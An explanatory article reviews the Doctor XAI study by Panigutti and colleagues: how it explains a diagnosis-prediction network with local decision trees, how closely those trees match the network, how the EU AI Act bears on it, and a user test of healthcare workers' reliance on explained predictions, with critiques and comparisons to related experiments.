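# Co-design of Human-Centred Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support: the Study by Panigutti and Colleagues

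## What was the study, and what problem did it address?

Clinical decision support systems are software that gives healthcare workers suggestions, alerts or predictions about a patient. In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) built and tested a way of explaining one such system, which uses the neural network Doctor AI to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit from those at earlier visits. Their method, Doctor XAI, identifies the past diagnoses that led to a prediction. The team showed these explanations on a screen and asked healthcare workers, mostly nurses, to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack with the AI's help, once with an explanation and once without. The 41 people whose answers the team analysed shifted their estimates further towards the AI's suggestion when they saw an explanation.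 Many also complained that the screen held too much information and too many diagnosis codes, and the team then redesigned it to show details only when the user asks for them.

### The basic concepts

Decision support is older than modern AI. It includes simple programs that warn doctors about two drugs that interact badly, as well as neural networks that forecast heart attacks. Clinicians have often disliked even the simple programs. Panigutti and colleagues list studies in which clinicians felt that the software threatened their autonomy, had no time for it, or found its interface poor. AI adds another difficulty, because staff often do not know what assumptions are built into a model or where it fails. The article cites a 2019 report by HIMSS, an association for health information technology, which estimated that 84% of healthcare providers in Europe had no AI system in use. That estimate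 helps explain the team's concern, but it predates the spread of chatbots and may not describe hospitals today.

Doctor AI is a black box, a model whose internal reasoning its users cannot follow. It takes in a patient's visits in order and computes its forecast through a long chain of arithmetic on numbers the network learned in training. A cardiologist would learn nothing from seeing those numbers. People can accept this in many other uses of AI. But doctors, as Panigutti and colleagues point out, have to explain clinical decisions to their patients and answer for a diagnosis that turns out badly, and a percentage alone is little help with either.

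Explainable AI (XAI) methods present the reasons for a model's output in terms people can understand. Two of the most popular, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each piece of input influenced a single prediction. Both work on any model in any field, from lending to radiology, but their explanations are not tailored to the needs of a particular kind of user. Doctor XAI is one of a smaller group of methods designed for medicine. It uses a standard classification of diseases to take into account how diagnoses are related.

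Trust calibration means matching one's trust in a system to how reliable it is. People usually hope that explanations will increase clinicians' trust in AI, which is an improvement only where the system deserves it. Clinicians who trust a system too much show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The article cites research in which clinicians took less initiative once they had automated suggestions, or accepted wrong diagnoses from an AI. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. Doctors also distrust AI for a practical reason, because the law on liability is unclear and they fear being blamed if something goes wrong.

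The existing evidence on whether explanations improve calibration was not especially encouraging. The team cites work in which explanations failed to stop people from relying on flawed algorithms, and other work suggesting that explanations can make over-reliance worse. They add that when an explanation takes real effort to evaluate, designers may have to build the system so that it forces users to think analytically. Novices also tend to rely on AI suggestions more than experts do. Most tests of explanations had used laypeople, so this team recruited healthcare workers and gave them a clinical task.

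Co-design means design in which the intended users actively help shape the product. Panigutti and colleagues describe a repeated process in which designers build a prototype, test it with users, learn what the explanation should have contained, redesign it and test again. Their article covers the first round. They did not involve users in developing Doctor XAI itself because they considered the work too technical, so healthcare workers took part only once there was a prototype to criticise.

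### Extracting an explanation and presenting it

The decision about when to involve users depends on a distinction the article makes throughout, between extracting an explanation from a model and presenting it to someone. The screens, text and interactions used to present it make up the explanation user interface. Panigutti and colleagues say that researchers had given this interface much less attention than extraction.

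In one of the article's examples, Doctor AI predicted a heart attack for a patient, and the extraction step produced a rule with several conditions. One condition was that diagnosis code 414.01 had the value 0.75, above a threshold of 0.375. That is fine as algorithm output but nearly useless at a bedside. The team's software then translated the condition into a sentence: doctors had diagnosed coronary atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, at least once in the patient's last two visits. The content is roughly the same, but a nurse can compare the sentence with what they already know about the patient.

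An explanation can fail because the method misdescribes the model, which good design can't fix, or because the interface presents an accurate explanation badly. Earlier research cited by Panigutti and colleagues also found that people trust automation more when its interface is easy to use, even though the interface doesn't change what the model can do. A better interface could therefore presumably raise trust in wrong predictions as easily as in right ones. Anyone who redesigns an explanation interface for clinicians has to check whether users judge the advice better afterwards, as well as whether they prefer the new version.

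Panigutti and colleagues argue that the interface had received so little attention because developers of XAI methods design explanations for themselves. They cite *Explainable machine learning in deployment* (2020), a survey by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, which found that machine learning engineers were the main users of explanations and used them to debug models during development. Andrea Brennen asked 60 stakeholders in 2020 what they wanted from explainable AI and found that debugging was only one of several needs. An engineer looking for a fault wants to see every input that affected the prediction, in the model's own coding, while a clinician with a patient waiting probably wants much less information, in medical language.

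The complaint is plausible but goes slightly beyond its evidence. A survey of who uses explanations does not show whom the methods were designed for, and general-purpose methods such as LIME may have ended up with engineers only because engineers could run them. Panigutti and colleagues also mention exceptions in medicine, where several projects had involved doctors in the design. In one of these, *CheXplain* (2020), Yao Xie and colleagues worked on explaining AI analysis of medical images to physicians. The best support for the complaint may be the experience of Panigutti's team, who conceded after the user test that their first explanation, like those of most current methods, was essentially a debugging tool and suited healthcare workers poorly.

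### The people and the sequence of work

The article has seven authors, who describe themselves as an interdisciplinary team of data scientists, human-computer interaction experts and designers. Most of them worked in Pisa. Dino Pedreschi was at the university there, Andrea Beretta, Daniele Fadda and Salvatore Rinzivillo were at the National Research Council (CNR), and Fosca Giannotti held posts at both the CNR and the Scuola Normale Superiore. Alan Perotti was at the CENTAI Institute in Turin. Cecilia Panigutti, the first author, was affiliated with both the University of Pisa and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, at Ispra in northern Italy. According to a note on the first page, the article expresses personal views, not an official position of the Commission. None of the seven listed a hospital or medical school, so the project had to get its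 clinical knowledge from outside the team, through the disease classification and the people who took the test. The main funding was a European Research Council grant for work on explainable AI.

In 2019 Panigutti, Pedreschi and two colleagues published a method for explaining models that predict several conditions at once. Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi followed it in 2020 with the original Doctor XAI paper, whose method also handled sequences of visits and used medical knowledge about how diseases relate. They presented it at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). That paper focused on extracting explanations from models. Members of the group later examined how explanations affect the people who read them, in a user study presented in 2022 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction.

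Panigutti (2022), a doctoral thesis at the Scuola Normale Superiore dated 27 May 2022 and titled *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*, draws three requirements from European ethical and legal guidelines: transparency, auditability and human oversight. The explanation methods address transparency. To address auditability, the thesis uses explanations to audit a fictional commercial decision support system. To address human oversight, it examines how explanations affect healthcare professionals' decisions. In the context of the thesis, the user test checked whether explanations help a person supervise a machine, which is a more demanding aim than getting that person to trust it.

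The team submitted the journal article on 6 March 2022, before the thesis was finished, and revised it that December. *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* accepted it on 14 February 2023 and printed it in its December 2023 issue. Compared with the 2020 paper, the article adds new mechanisms to the method, a fuller technical evaluation, the interface, its user test and its redesign.

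### The AI Act

The team also had a legal motive. Their article cites the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as requiring high-risk systems to have interfaces through which users can interpret the output. The adopted Act still requires interpretable output. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately"; for medical software, the deployer would typically be a hospital. *Article 14*, in the same edition, requires providers to design systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias. These aims can conflict, because an explanation that helps a nurse interpret a prediction may also make the prediction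 more persuasive.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review (2026) counts medical devices among those products, so a commercial version of Doctor AI would most likely fall under the later date. The duties may also be lighter than Articles 13 and 14 suggest, because the regulation lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

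*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, a paper by Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues for the 2023 FAccT conference, argues that the Act neither requires explainable AI (XAI) nor bans black boxes. On their reading, the Act pursues its goals through transparency, which includes documentation, and through human oversight, while XAI is still being actively researched and has technical limits. They were analysing the proposal, but the adopted wording fits their view. Article 13 asks for information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and Article 14 names interpretation tools as an example of what an overseer might use. A hospital supplier could therefore try to comply with or without a method like Doctor XAI. The Act is even less specific about how to present explanations. *Assessing XAI Methods against AI Act Requirements* (2026) also separates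 extracting explanations from presenting them, and it covers only extraction because legal requirements typically concern an explanation's content and a reasonable level of clarity, and seldom how it reaches the user. Article 14 does call for interface tools, but it leaves designers to decide what a nurse should see on the screen and in what order.

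## How does Doctor XAI explain a prediction?

Doctor XAI runs Doctor AI on many artificial patients who resemble the real one, then fits a small decision tree to the predictions. It does not use the network's internal workings. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow, and the tests that led to the real patient's result become the explanation. LIME introduced the idea of imitating a black box with a simple model for cases similar to the one being explained, and Doctor XAI adapts it to medical records.

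### The records and the network

The data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified patient records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Panigutti and colleagues kept the 43,697 patients who had at least two admissions with ICD-9 codes, the diagnosis codes from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. They averaged just under four admissions each, with about 11 codes per admission. The software represents a patient as a list of visits and each visit as a list of codes, leaving out test results, drugs and the time between visits. The codes are a rough guide to health, since hospitals assign them for billing at the end of a stay. Panigutti warns in her thesis that they can misrepresent a patient's condition.

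Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) introduced the network in *Doctor AI* and trained it on data from 263,706 patients of Sutter Health, a large American healthcare group. After each visit, the network updates a long list of numbers that represents the patient's state, then uses the list to compute a score for every diagnosis that might come up at the next visit. Panigutti's team retrained the network on MIMIC-IV to predict 273 broader disease categories, known as CCS categories, instead of 8,259 separate codes. Category 100, for instance, contains all the codes for a heart attack (acute myocardial infarction).

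The usual measure for such a model is recall@k, the share of a patient's actual next diagnoses that appear among the model's k top-ranked predictions. If the next visit brings eight diagnoses and four of them are in the top ten, recall@10 is 0.5. Choi and colleagues compared this to the way doctors list the most probable diagnoses before narrowing them down. However, recall@k does not count false alarms, and for a patient with 11 diagnoses, at least 19 predictions in a 30-item list must be wrong.

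On MIMIC-IV, Doctor AI had a recall@10 of 0.48 and a recall@30 of 0.70. Panigutti and colleagues describe this as in line with the original paper, but the best figures for diagnoses in that paper were higher, at 0.64 and 0.80. Some of the gap may come from the data. Visits in the original Sutter data averaged about three codes, while a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV can have more than ten diagnoses, which a list of ten guesses cannot fully cover.

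Doctor AI has also performed worse than a very simple baseline at recall@10. In *Doctor XAI*, Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) trained it on MIMIC-III, an older database that gave them only 7,499 usable patients. Doctor AI scored 0.350, against 0.383 for a baseline that predicts the most frequent diagnoses from the patient's earlier visits. Doctor AI did better than the baseline at recall@20 and recall@30. Panigutti and colleagues attributed the weak result to the small dataset and added that good predictions were not their goal. The decision tree has to reproduce Doctor AI's output, so for their purposes that output is the right answer whether or not the patient develops the disease.

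That justifies not worrying about accuracy when testing an explainer, but not when using one on a ward, where a faithful explanation of a bad prediction doesn't help anyone. The 2023 article does not report the same baseline for MIMIC-IV, so it is hard to tell how much the network improves on it there.

Doctor AI is also old. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*, a review of 84 studies, describes a growing use of transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, for sequences of diagnoses. One such model, Delphi-2M, predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). Doctor AI's task, next-visit prediction, is still current. *EviCare* (2026) tests language models and other systems on it with MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Because Doctor XAI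 needs only a model's inputs and outputs, it could in principle explain these newer models too.

### Finding similar patients

Doctor XAI first selects the k patients in the database who are most similar to the one in question. It measures similarity with the ICD-9 ontology because, as Panigutti and colleagues point out, comparing only which codes two patients have would put a patient with a broken hand as far from one with a broken wrist as from one with food poisoning. The ontology is a machine-readable tree in which each diagnosis sits below a more general one. For example, acidosis (276.2) belongs to category 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. That category belongs to the block 270–279, which belongs to the chapter 240–279 on endocrine and metabolic diseases, and the chapter is directly below the root, "disease".

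The Wu-Palmer score rates two codes as more similar the further down the tree they part:

$$\mathrm{WuP}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(c_1,L)+d(c_2,L)+2\,d(L,R)}$$

Here $L$ is the lowest concept above both codes, $R$ is the root, and $d$ is the number of steps between two points. Codes 276.1 (hyposmolality, or over-diluted blood) and 276.2 meet at 276, one step above each of them and three steps below the root, so their similarity is 6/(1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. A code has similarity 1 with itself, and two codes that meet only at the root have similarity 0.

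The distance between two visits is the smallest total penalty for editing one list of codes into the other. Adding or deleting a code adds 1 to the penalty. Replacing a code adds 1 minus the similarity between the two codes, so swapping hyposmolality for acidosis adds only 0.25. The software compares whole patient histories using dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences even when they run at different speeds, so one visit can match several visits in the other history.

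The edit distance fits the data a little awkwardly because it depends on the order of codes within a visit, which has no meaning in this method. Two visits with the same two unrelated codes in opposite order would have a distance of 2 when it should be 0. Sorting the codes first would solve this, but the article does not mention doing so.

### Making artificial patients

A handful of similar patients is a thin basis for training a tree, so Doctor XAI creates synthetic neighbours, artificial patients made by removing diagnoses from the real neighbours' records. It picks one code at random and masks every code in the record with the same first three digits. In the article's example the pick falls on 276.4, a mixed acid-base disorder:

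| Visit | Original record | After masking 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | none |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

The record contains seven different codes. Masking them individually would allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, many of which would remove one disorder but keep a closely related one. Grouping the codes by their first three digits gives three conditions and only 2³ = 8 combinations. Each shows what Doctor AI predicts when whole conditions are present or absent.

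Panigutti and colleagues chose to mask codes instead of replacing them because replacement would add more noise. They altered the neighbours' records rather than the patient's own because variations on a single patient might all receive the same prediction, and a decision tree cannot learn what separates two outcomes from examples of only one.

The team acknowledges that how to generate meaningful artificial patients is still an open question. The ICD-9 tree is of limited help because some complications are far from their cause in it. Diabetes has code 250, in the endocrine chapter, but nerve damage from diabetes has code 357.2, among diseases of the nervous system. Masking 250 could therefore produce a patient with diabetic nerve damage but no diabetes.

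For data without an ontology, Doctor XAI uses a cruder method. It converts the neighbours' records into numbers and draws a new value for each diagnosis from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the neighbours' average and spread. This treats every diagnosis as independent of the others. The team calls that assumption unrealistic, but notes that LIME and other popular methods make it too.

### From visits to a rule

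Doctor AI now predicts the next visit of each artificial patient, and these predictions are what the tree has to learn. A standard decision tree needs a fixed row of numbers for each patient, so the software compresses the history of each code into a single number. For a patient $P$ with visits $V_1, \dots, V_n$, the number for code $c$ is

$$\mathrm{EN}(c,P)=\sum_{i\,:\,c\in V_i}\frac{1}{2^{\,n-i+1}}$$

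A diagnosis at the last visit adds 0.5, one at the visit before adds 0.25, one at the visit before that adds 0.125, and so on. In the original record above, code 276.2 appears at the first and fourth visits and scores 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625. Code 530.1 appears only at the second visit and scores 0.125. Every combination of visits gives a different number, so the encoding keeps the order of events. It doesn't include dates, so a diagnosis at the most recent visit adds 0.5 whether that visit was last week or five years ago.

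After training the tree, the software follows the real patient's path from the first test to the final prediction. The tests along that path make up the rule. In the earlier heart-attack example, Panigutti and colleagues list three conditions, including the one on coronary atherosclerosis. The patient had also had an angioplasty, a procedure that widens a blocked heart artery. The codes for atherosclerosis and angioplasty both appeared at each of the last two visits, so each has a score of 0.75.

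| Diagnosis | Patient's score | Test in the tree | Rounded test | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past angioplasty (V45.82) | 0.75 | above 0.3125 | at least 0.25 | diagnosed at least once in the last two visits |
| Coronary atherosclerosis (414.01) | 0.75 | above 0.375 | at least 0.25 | diagnosed at least once in the last two visits |
| Nerve damage from diabetes (357.2) | 0 | at most 0.34375 | below 0.5 | not diagnosed in the last visit |

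To put the tests into words, the software rounds each threshold to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with "above" thresholds rounded down and "at most" thresholds rounded up. If the path tests the same code twice in the same direction, the software keeps the stricter test. It then replaces each test with a set phrase, joins the phrases with "and", and ends the sentence with "therefore acute myocardial infarction". In this version the sentence still contained the ICD-9 codes, which many users disliked.

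The third condition makes little medical sense. Diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, so a doctor would be unlikely to give the absence of diabetic nerve damage as a reason to expect a heart attack. The condition only marks a point where the tree separated this patient from neighbours with other predictions, though the word "therefore" can make it look like a medical argument.

The rounding also weakens the tests, as the team says, so the sentence is looser than the rule. By the formulas, an angioplasty recorded only at the second-to-last visit scores 0.25. This fits the sentence, which requires one diagnosis in the last two visits, but fails the tree's test of 0.3125. For the negative condition, diabetic nerve damage recorded at the second-to-last and third-to-last visits, but not at the last, scores 0.375, which also fits the sentence but fails the tree's test.

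The sentence is still true of the patient it describes, but a nurse who remembers it as a general pattern may expect the same prediction for a patient whom the tree would treat differently. The 2020 paper translated thresholds more precisely. In one rule, Panigutti and colleagues took a threshold of 0.12 for code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, to mean a diagnosis in the last three visits, which matches the test well. Under the 2023 scheme, that threshold would drop to 0 and the phrase would be just "diagnosed at least once".

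### How closely does the tree follow Doctor AI?

Fidelity is how closely the tree reproduces Doctor AI's predictions on similar patients. Panigutti and colleagues measured it for 1,000 randomly chosen patients with common heart conditions, using synthetic neighbours held back from training. Each prediction covers many diseases, so they scored agreement with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tree misses diagnoses or wrongly adds them.

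They compared trees trained on real neighbours with trees trained on synthetic ones, each with and without the ontology. The versions without it chose neighbours by their overlap in codes and created artificial patients with the bell-curve method. Mean fidelity was as follows:

| Trained on | Ontology | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours | no | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
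| Synthetic neighbours | no | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Real neighbours | yes | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Synthetic neighbours | yes | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Fidelity falls slightly as k grows. According to the team, this is because a larger k brings in patients less like the one in question, so the tree has to imitate Doctor AI over a wider range of cases. For the best version, rule length did not change significantly with k.

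The article also reports a perfect average "hit", meaning that the tree agreed with Doctor AI on the patient in question. This test is easier than it sounds, because the hit score appears to be the share of all disease categories on which the two models agree. A tree that disagreed with Doctor AI on one of the 273 categories would still score 0.996.

The team repeated the comparison for explanations of single-disease predictions, the kind they later showed to healthcare workers, and saw the same pattern. However, they had only 33 patients for heart attacks.

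The ontology's real advantage is probably smaller than in these figures. Both papers describe testing trees on held-out synthetic neighbours, and neither mentions a common test set for all versions. The team seems to have tested the ontology versions on patients made by masking and the others on patients made with the bell-curve method. If masked patients are easier to predict, the ontology versions would score higher even if their trees were no better.

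Results from the 2020 paper suggest that masked patients are an easier test. Trees trained on real neighbours, chosen with the ontology at k = 10, had a fidelity of 0.81 on masked patients but 0.70 on bell-curve patients. The training method was the same, so the difference must come almost entirely from the test. Trees whose neighbours were chosen without the ontology scored 0.71 on bell-curve patients, so using the ontology brought no benefit on that test. Those experiments used MIMIC-III and a general sample of patients, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the 2023 study. But the gap between 0.73 and 0.83 for real neighbours in the later study is about the same size and could well have the same cause.

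Masked patients may be easier because masking only deletes whole conditions. There are fewer ways to do that, so a held-out patient may be nearly identical to one in the training set.

The gain from synthetic neighbours is more believable, since the comparisons between 0.73 and 0.80 and between 0.83 and 0.90 seem to use the same kind of test. But the trees trained on artificial patients had the advantage of being tested on artificial patients too. The 2020 paper describes the gain as holding for every k, but at k = 30 its averages show that synthetic training lowered fidelity in both bell-curve versions, in one of them from 0.69 to 0.47.

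### Limits of imitation

A fidelity of 0.90 means that the tree usually predicts what Doctor AI predicts. It doesn't show whether the patient will have a heart attack, whether a clinician can understand the rule, or whether the two models reach their predictions in the same way. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey of clinicians, notes that researchers have questioned explanations of this type because the explaining model works differently from the model it explains.

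Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *X-FEMR* that simple stand-ins for modern medical models, such as decision trees, cannot capture long and irregular health records. They trained a small transformer to imitate a larger one, then needed SHAP to find out which record entries had influenced the smaller model. They still list a mismatch between the two models as a limitation. But their patients averaged around 2,400 recorded events, compared with roughly 42 diagnosis codes per patient in Panigutti's data. Doctor XAI's tree also only has to work in the neighbourhood of one patient. A tree is therefore a more reasonable choice for Doctor AI than for the newest models.

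One of two further objections Panigutti discusses in her thesis is that the explanations can be unstable. The method generates artificial patients partly at random, so running it twice on the same patient can produce two different explanations, which would be hard to defend in a hospital. She suggests generating several sets of artificial patients and merging the results, but this would take much longer. The 2023 study did not measure speed because the team prepared its explanations in advance.

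The other objection is that hospitals should use models people can understand, since with an explainer users must rely on the accuracy of two models. Panigutti calls this a valid criticism, but replies that explainers help developers find faults, that an equally accurate simple model may not exist or may be hard to find, and that outsiders have no other way to audit a commercial system whose workings are secret. The last reply seems the strongest. A hospital that builds its own model can check whether it needs a black box, and on MIMIC-III a simple count of past diagnoses, which needs no explainer, did better than Doctor AI's top ten predictions.

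## Did the explanations change clinicians' judgement?

The shift towards the AI's suggestion was the only clear effect of the explanations. Participants did not report trusting the system more when they saw an explanation, and they were no more confident in their estimates or keener to use the system. Panigutti and colleagues take the shift as evidence of greater trust, but the test can't quite support that, partly because the AI was right about every patient. Other teams' experiments have had mixed results.

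### The test

The team recruited 45 healthcare workers through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and paid each of them £6.20. They dropped one person who failed an attention check and three whose first estimate was already 100% and so did not differ from the AI's answer. The remaining 41 were 11 doctors, 26 nurses, a paramedic, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance dispatcher. Their average age was 39, and 31 of them were women.

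Each participant looked at a patient's past diagnoses and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, from 0 to 100%. They then saw the AI's prediction and estimated again, rating their confidence both times. They did this for two similar patients. For one patient the screen showed only the prediction, while for the other it also highlighted the diagnoses behind the prediction and explained them in a sentence. The team randomly varied which screen came first, so that practice would not favour either. They do not say whether they also swapped the patients between the screens. If one patient always came with the explanation, some of the difference between the screens' results could be due to the patient.

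The main measure was the weight of advice, which comes from psychological research on how people use an adviser's opinion when the decision remains theirs:

$$\mathrm{WOA}=\frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $F$ is the final one and $A$ is the advice. A nurse who starts at 40, sees advice of 100 and ends at 60 has moved 20 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.33. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

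$A$ was 100 for every patient because the AI predicted only whether there would be a heart attack, and the team counted "yes" as 100%. This conversion is slightly odd, since a nurse who took "yes" to mean a risk of about 80%, and went from 40 to 80, would have accepted the advice completely but scored only 0.67. The problem applies to both screens, so it probably matters little when comparing them.

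### Four predictions, one confirmed

The team predicted that an explanation would have four effects. They compared each person's results on the two screens with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction.

| Predicted effect of the explanation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People take more of the AI's advice | Weight of advice | Median 0.33 with, 0.12 without (p = 0.003) |
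| They feel more confident | Change in confidence after the advice | No significant difference (p = 0.566) |
| They are keener to use the system | Questionnaire, scored 1 to 5 | Median 3.0 with, 3.3 without (p = 0.231) |
| They say they trust it more | Questions on reliability, predictability and efficiency | No significant difference (p = 0.461) |

The effect on advice-taking is fairly large. For a person who starts at 40, a weight of 0.12 gives a final estimate of about 47, while a weight of 0.33 gives 60. The effect would also remain significant after correcting for four hypothesis tests, which would require a p-value below 0.0125.

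With only 41 participants, the other three results don't rule out an effect of explanations on attitudes. But they show no sign of a benefit that a larger sample would have made clear. The median intention to use the system was slightly lower with the explanation, as was the median rating for ease of use (3.5 against 3.8, p = 0.070).

Panigutti and colleagues suggest that the reason is the explanation's poor fit with its users. They point out that people who rated the explanation more highly were also keener to use the system (a correlation of 0.60) and said they trusted the system more (0.72). If the suggestion is right, a better explanation would also have raised intention to use the system and trust in it.

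The correlations are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. People who like a system tend to rate it highly on every questionnaire. The questionnaire on explanation quality also asked whether the explanation was trustworthy, so some correlation with trust was almost inevitable. The participants' written complaints about the screen are better evidence that the explanation was a poor fit.

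The team also suggests that people did not notice the explanation's influence. The weight of advice was the only measure not based on self-reported attitudes, and the only one that changed.

### Did people trust the AI more?

Panigutti and colleagues call the weight of advice a measure of implicit trust because earlier research found that people take more advice from sources they trust. But people may take more advice without having more trust. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. By their definitions, the heart-attack test found a change in reliance but not in trust.

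Reliance can rise without trust because an explanation from Doctor XAI also contains information about the patient, such as a past angioplasty. A nurse who had overlooked that in a long list of codes could reasonably raise the estimate on medical grounds without trusting the AI any more than before. This would fit the unchanged trust scores at least as well as unconscious trust does. A third screen, with the same diagnoses highlighted but no prediction, would have helped to distinguish between these two possibilities.

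The choice of patients is a more serious limitation. The team used only patients whom the AI had correctly predicted would have a heart attack, so that its accuracy would not be another variable. Participants who moved their estimates towards 100 were therefore always moving towards the right answer. A screen that persuaded them to accept the prediction without explaining it would have done just as well.

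Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as moving towards a model's estimate when one's own is closer to the truth. Nobody could do that in the heart-attack test because the AI's answer was always exactly right, so the test can't show whether people's trust was justified or was automation bias. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge this and say that explanations might work differently when the advice is wrong. They are also uneasy that people followed the AI more while complaining that the explanation overloaded them.

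The formula is also flawed because it uses absolute values, so it counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it. Someone who starts at 80, 20 points below the advice, and drops to 40 after finding the explanation unconvincing has moved 40 points. This gives a score of 2, twice that of someone who adopts the AI's answer outright. Since nobody could go above 100%, a score over 1 in this test could only mean that someone had moved away from the advice.

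The team does not report how many people moved away from the advice. One or two would hardly affect a rank-based test, but several could, and a strange explanation might well put people off. Nicolson and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the absolute values, so that a move away gets a negative score.

### The 2022 paper

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had already reported nearly the same result in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. The 28 healthcare workers in that study had a median weight of advice of 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without (p = 0.002). The median of 0 means that at least half did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction.

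The two samples almost certainly overlap, so this doesn't count as an independent replication. Both papers contain identical quotes from participants and report the same percentages of participants who had no trouble with each screen. Both samples include exactly one healthcare assistant, one dietetic assistant and one ambulance dispatcher. The later sample has six more doctors, six more nurses and one paramedic, which accounts for all 13 extra people.

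Some errors in the 2023 article are further evidence that the 2022 and 2023 papers report a single experiment, which grew between the two. The 2023 article gives the number of excluded participants as three, the 2022 figure, but lists four. It also labels the two correlations with explanation quality as if they came from 28 people, although the values are new. The team probably updated an earlier text and missed a few details.

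If so, the explanation seems to have affected the 13 newcomers less than the original 28. If both groups had reacted alike, the p-value should have fallen well below 0.001 with the larger sample. Instead it rose slightly, and the gap between the medians shrank from 0.31 to 0.21. Six of the newcomers would have been doctors, compared with five of the original 28, so perhaps doctors are harder to sway, though 13 people are far too few to tell.

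When the AI's advice came without an explanation, people in the 2023 sample who were less familiar with estimating heart-attack risk gave it more weight (the correlation between familiarity and weight of advice was −0.51).

### Experiments by other teams

Many other studies have asked clinicians about AI explanations, but fewer have measured how the explanations affect their decisions. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support. Explanations generally improved clinicians' trust and their confidence in a diagnosis, but they also often added mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians, so the heart-attack test was comparatively large.

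Much of this evidence comes from interviews, questionnaires and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud, and people can like an explanation without using it. In one study that Gambetti and colleagues describe, clinicians found it helpful to see the main factors behind a prediction of a dangerous heart rhythm, but the explanation did not change what they did. In another, explanations convinced sleep technicians that the AI was right but did not show them which predictions were ambiguous. But the survey also includes an experiment with radiologists in which explanations reduced the number of false lessons people learned from a poorly performing AI.

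The study most similar to the heart-attack test is *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, by Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023). They also predicted that an explanation would increase the weight given to advice. At the Medical University of Vienna, 32 doctors read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each one's chance of survival before and after seeing an AI's estimate. About half of the AI's estimates, chosen at random, came with an explanation. The study collected 1,888 pairs of judgements, compared with 82 in the heart-attack test.

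The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without (p = 0.115). Laxar and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 0.2, about the gap between the medians in the heart-attack test, so they would probably have noticed an effect of that size. They limited scores to between 0 and 1, so a move away from the advice counted as no move.

At least seven months after the experiment, the doctors who still remembered the two systems rated their trust in the explained one at a median of 7 out of 10, and in the other at 4. This is the reverse of the heart-attack test, where behaviour changed and stated trust did not. Such old memories are weak evidence, but the two studies together make it hard to treat advice-taking as a measure of trust. The Viennese doctors also seem to have known how much the AI affected them, since those who said it had influenced them more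 had a higher weight of advice (a correlation of 0.81). This counts a little against the idea that clinicians are unaware of an AI's influence, though it doesn't show that they could sense the effect of an explanation in particular.

Unlike Doctor XAI's explanations, those in the Viennese experiment were fake. Both systems in that experiment showed the same predefined survival estimates, and the explanation was a graphic of real and invented factors with randomly generated values. Some doctors questioned these. The result therefore shows that a graphic that only looks like an explanation does not make doctors follow advice, at least under time pressure. Doctor XAI pointed to diagnoses that the patient really had. If its effect came from that information, the two results are compatible.

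Nicolson and colleagues used genuine explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, 65 images at a time. They did this first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of images from the AI's training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. Neither the last improvement nor the rise in the weight of advice, from 0.65 to 0.71, was statistically significant.

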